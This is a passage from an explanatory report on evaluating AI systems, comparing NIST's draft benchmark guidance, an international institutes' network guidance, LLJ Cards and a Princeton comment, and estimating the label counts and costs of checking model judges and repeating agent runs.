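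Of the separate layers, correcting a judge with a random human sample has the best support, from the statistical theory and simulations described earlier. The case for reviewing disagreements rests partly on Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, in which judges were far less accurate on the answers they disagreed about. Reviewing only disagreements would miss the mistakes that judges share, so the random sample has to include outputs on which they agree.

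The evidence for having people read raw outputs comes from individual cases. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual audits found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed, but it gives no counts. Nobody seems to have compared a full evaluation pipeline with a simpler one on the same product.

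How much the judge should decide also depends on the subject. Kim accepts replacing human labels when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but wants experts to remain the standard for safety and mental health.

### Four documents and where they agree

NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and written for technical staff. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and report the results. The Network's document still cited the draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

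NIST has asked for comments on further drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build their own tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another, released on 24 November, about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

The Network consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The UK institute presented the Network's guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover agents or the design of new tests. Its agreement with NIST's guidance is weak evidence that both are right, because the Network built on NIST's draft. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the members'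 early consensus reflected NIST's own work.

*LLJ Cards* comes from a university group and covers only model judges. It has 45 questions on five cards, about the context, the criteria, the pilot, the final pipeline and the check of the results. One question is whether the concept should be evaluated at all. Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from existing research and did not test whether teams that answer them produce better evaluations.

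All three documents start with the purpose of the evaluation and recommend reporting settings in enough detail for others to interpret the result. The Network and *LLJ Cards* both recommend checking judges against people, but neither specifies how many labels or how much agreement is enough. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this depends on the task.

The formulas given earlier can be used to estimate how many labels are needed. If a judge catches about 90% of bad outputs, measuring that rate to within 10 points takes about 35 bad outputs. If one output in five is bad, getting that many from a random sample takes about 175 labels. Measuring the rate to within 5 points takes about 690 labels.

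The fourth document, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), comes from the group behind the agent reliability work described earlier. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to reword instructions, simulate technical faults, and ask agents how confident they are.

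Their request makes most sense for agents that act without supervision. Even for those agents, five runs are better for exposing unreliability than for confirming reliability, because an agent that passes all five could still have a true success rate of 57% on that task.

The comment also warns about faulty answer keys. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When researchers at Princeton University removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved. A team should therefore check its test items before it pays for repeated runs.

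### Choices the guidance leaves open

Evaluators still have to choose between giving every model the same prompt and finding the best prompt for each. The Network always wants the same rubric and graders for all models, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what a model can do. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much work should go into each model's prompt. A company that spends a week on prompts for its own model and an hour on prompts for a rival's will produce a misleading comparison.

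NIST's draft encourages evaluators to release transcripts, and the Princeton researchers consider this essential for checking safety. The Network, however, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. A full transcript contains the question and often the answer, so an evaluator can't release full transcripts and keep the same items private.

Automation can also change what a team decides to measure. The Network warns that evaluators may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily, and asks them to justify using automatic grading. NFHA found that the most important decisions in its own housing test came at the start, when it defined what to measure; even a well-run test can miss discrimination if it wasn't designed to detect it.

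### What full reporting costs a small team

Documenting and sharing methods was the least common of the ten practices in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews. Only six of the 19 people described doing it.

Filling in the forms isn't very expensive. If each of the 45 questions in *LLJ Cards* takes ten minutes, the whole set takes seven and a half hours and costs $450 at the rate used above. Many answers will carry over to the next evaluation. Collecting the evidence costs more. Two hundred human labels take about 17 hours and cost $1,000, or twice that with a second reader, and the team needs new labels when it changes the judge. Five runs per task would raise the cost of a 300-task agent test from about $550 to $2,760 at the leaderboard's average price.

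Chehbouni and colleagues try to limit the work by doing the heaviest testing in the pilot, on a small set of random and difficult cases. The Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with little money should do first, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Some evaluation work can wait until after the run. Software can automatically save the model version, prompts, settings and outputs with almost no extra effort, and a team can use these records to add human labels or error bars months later. Without them, the team may have to repeat the whole test, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.
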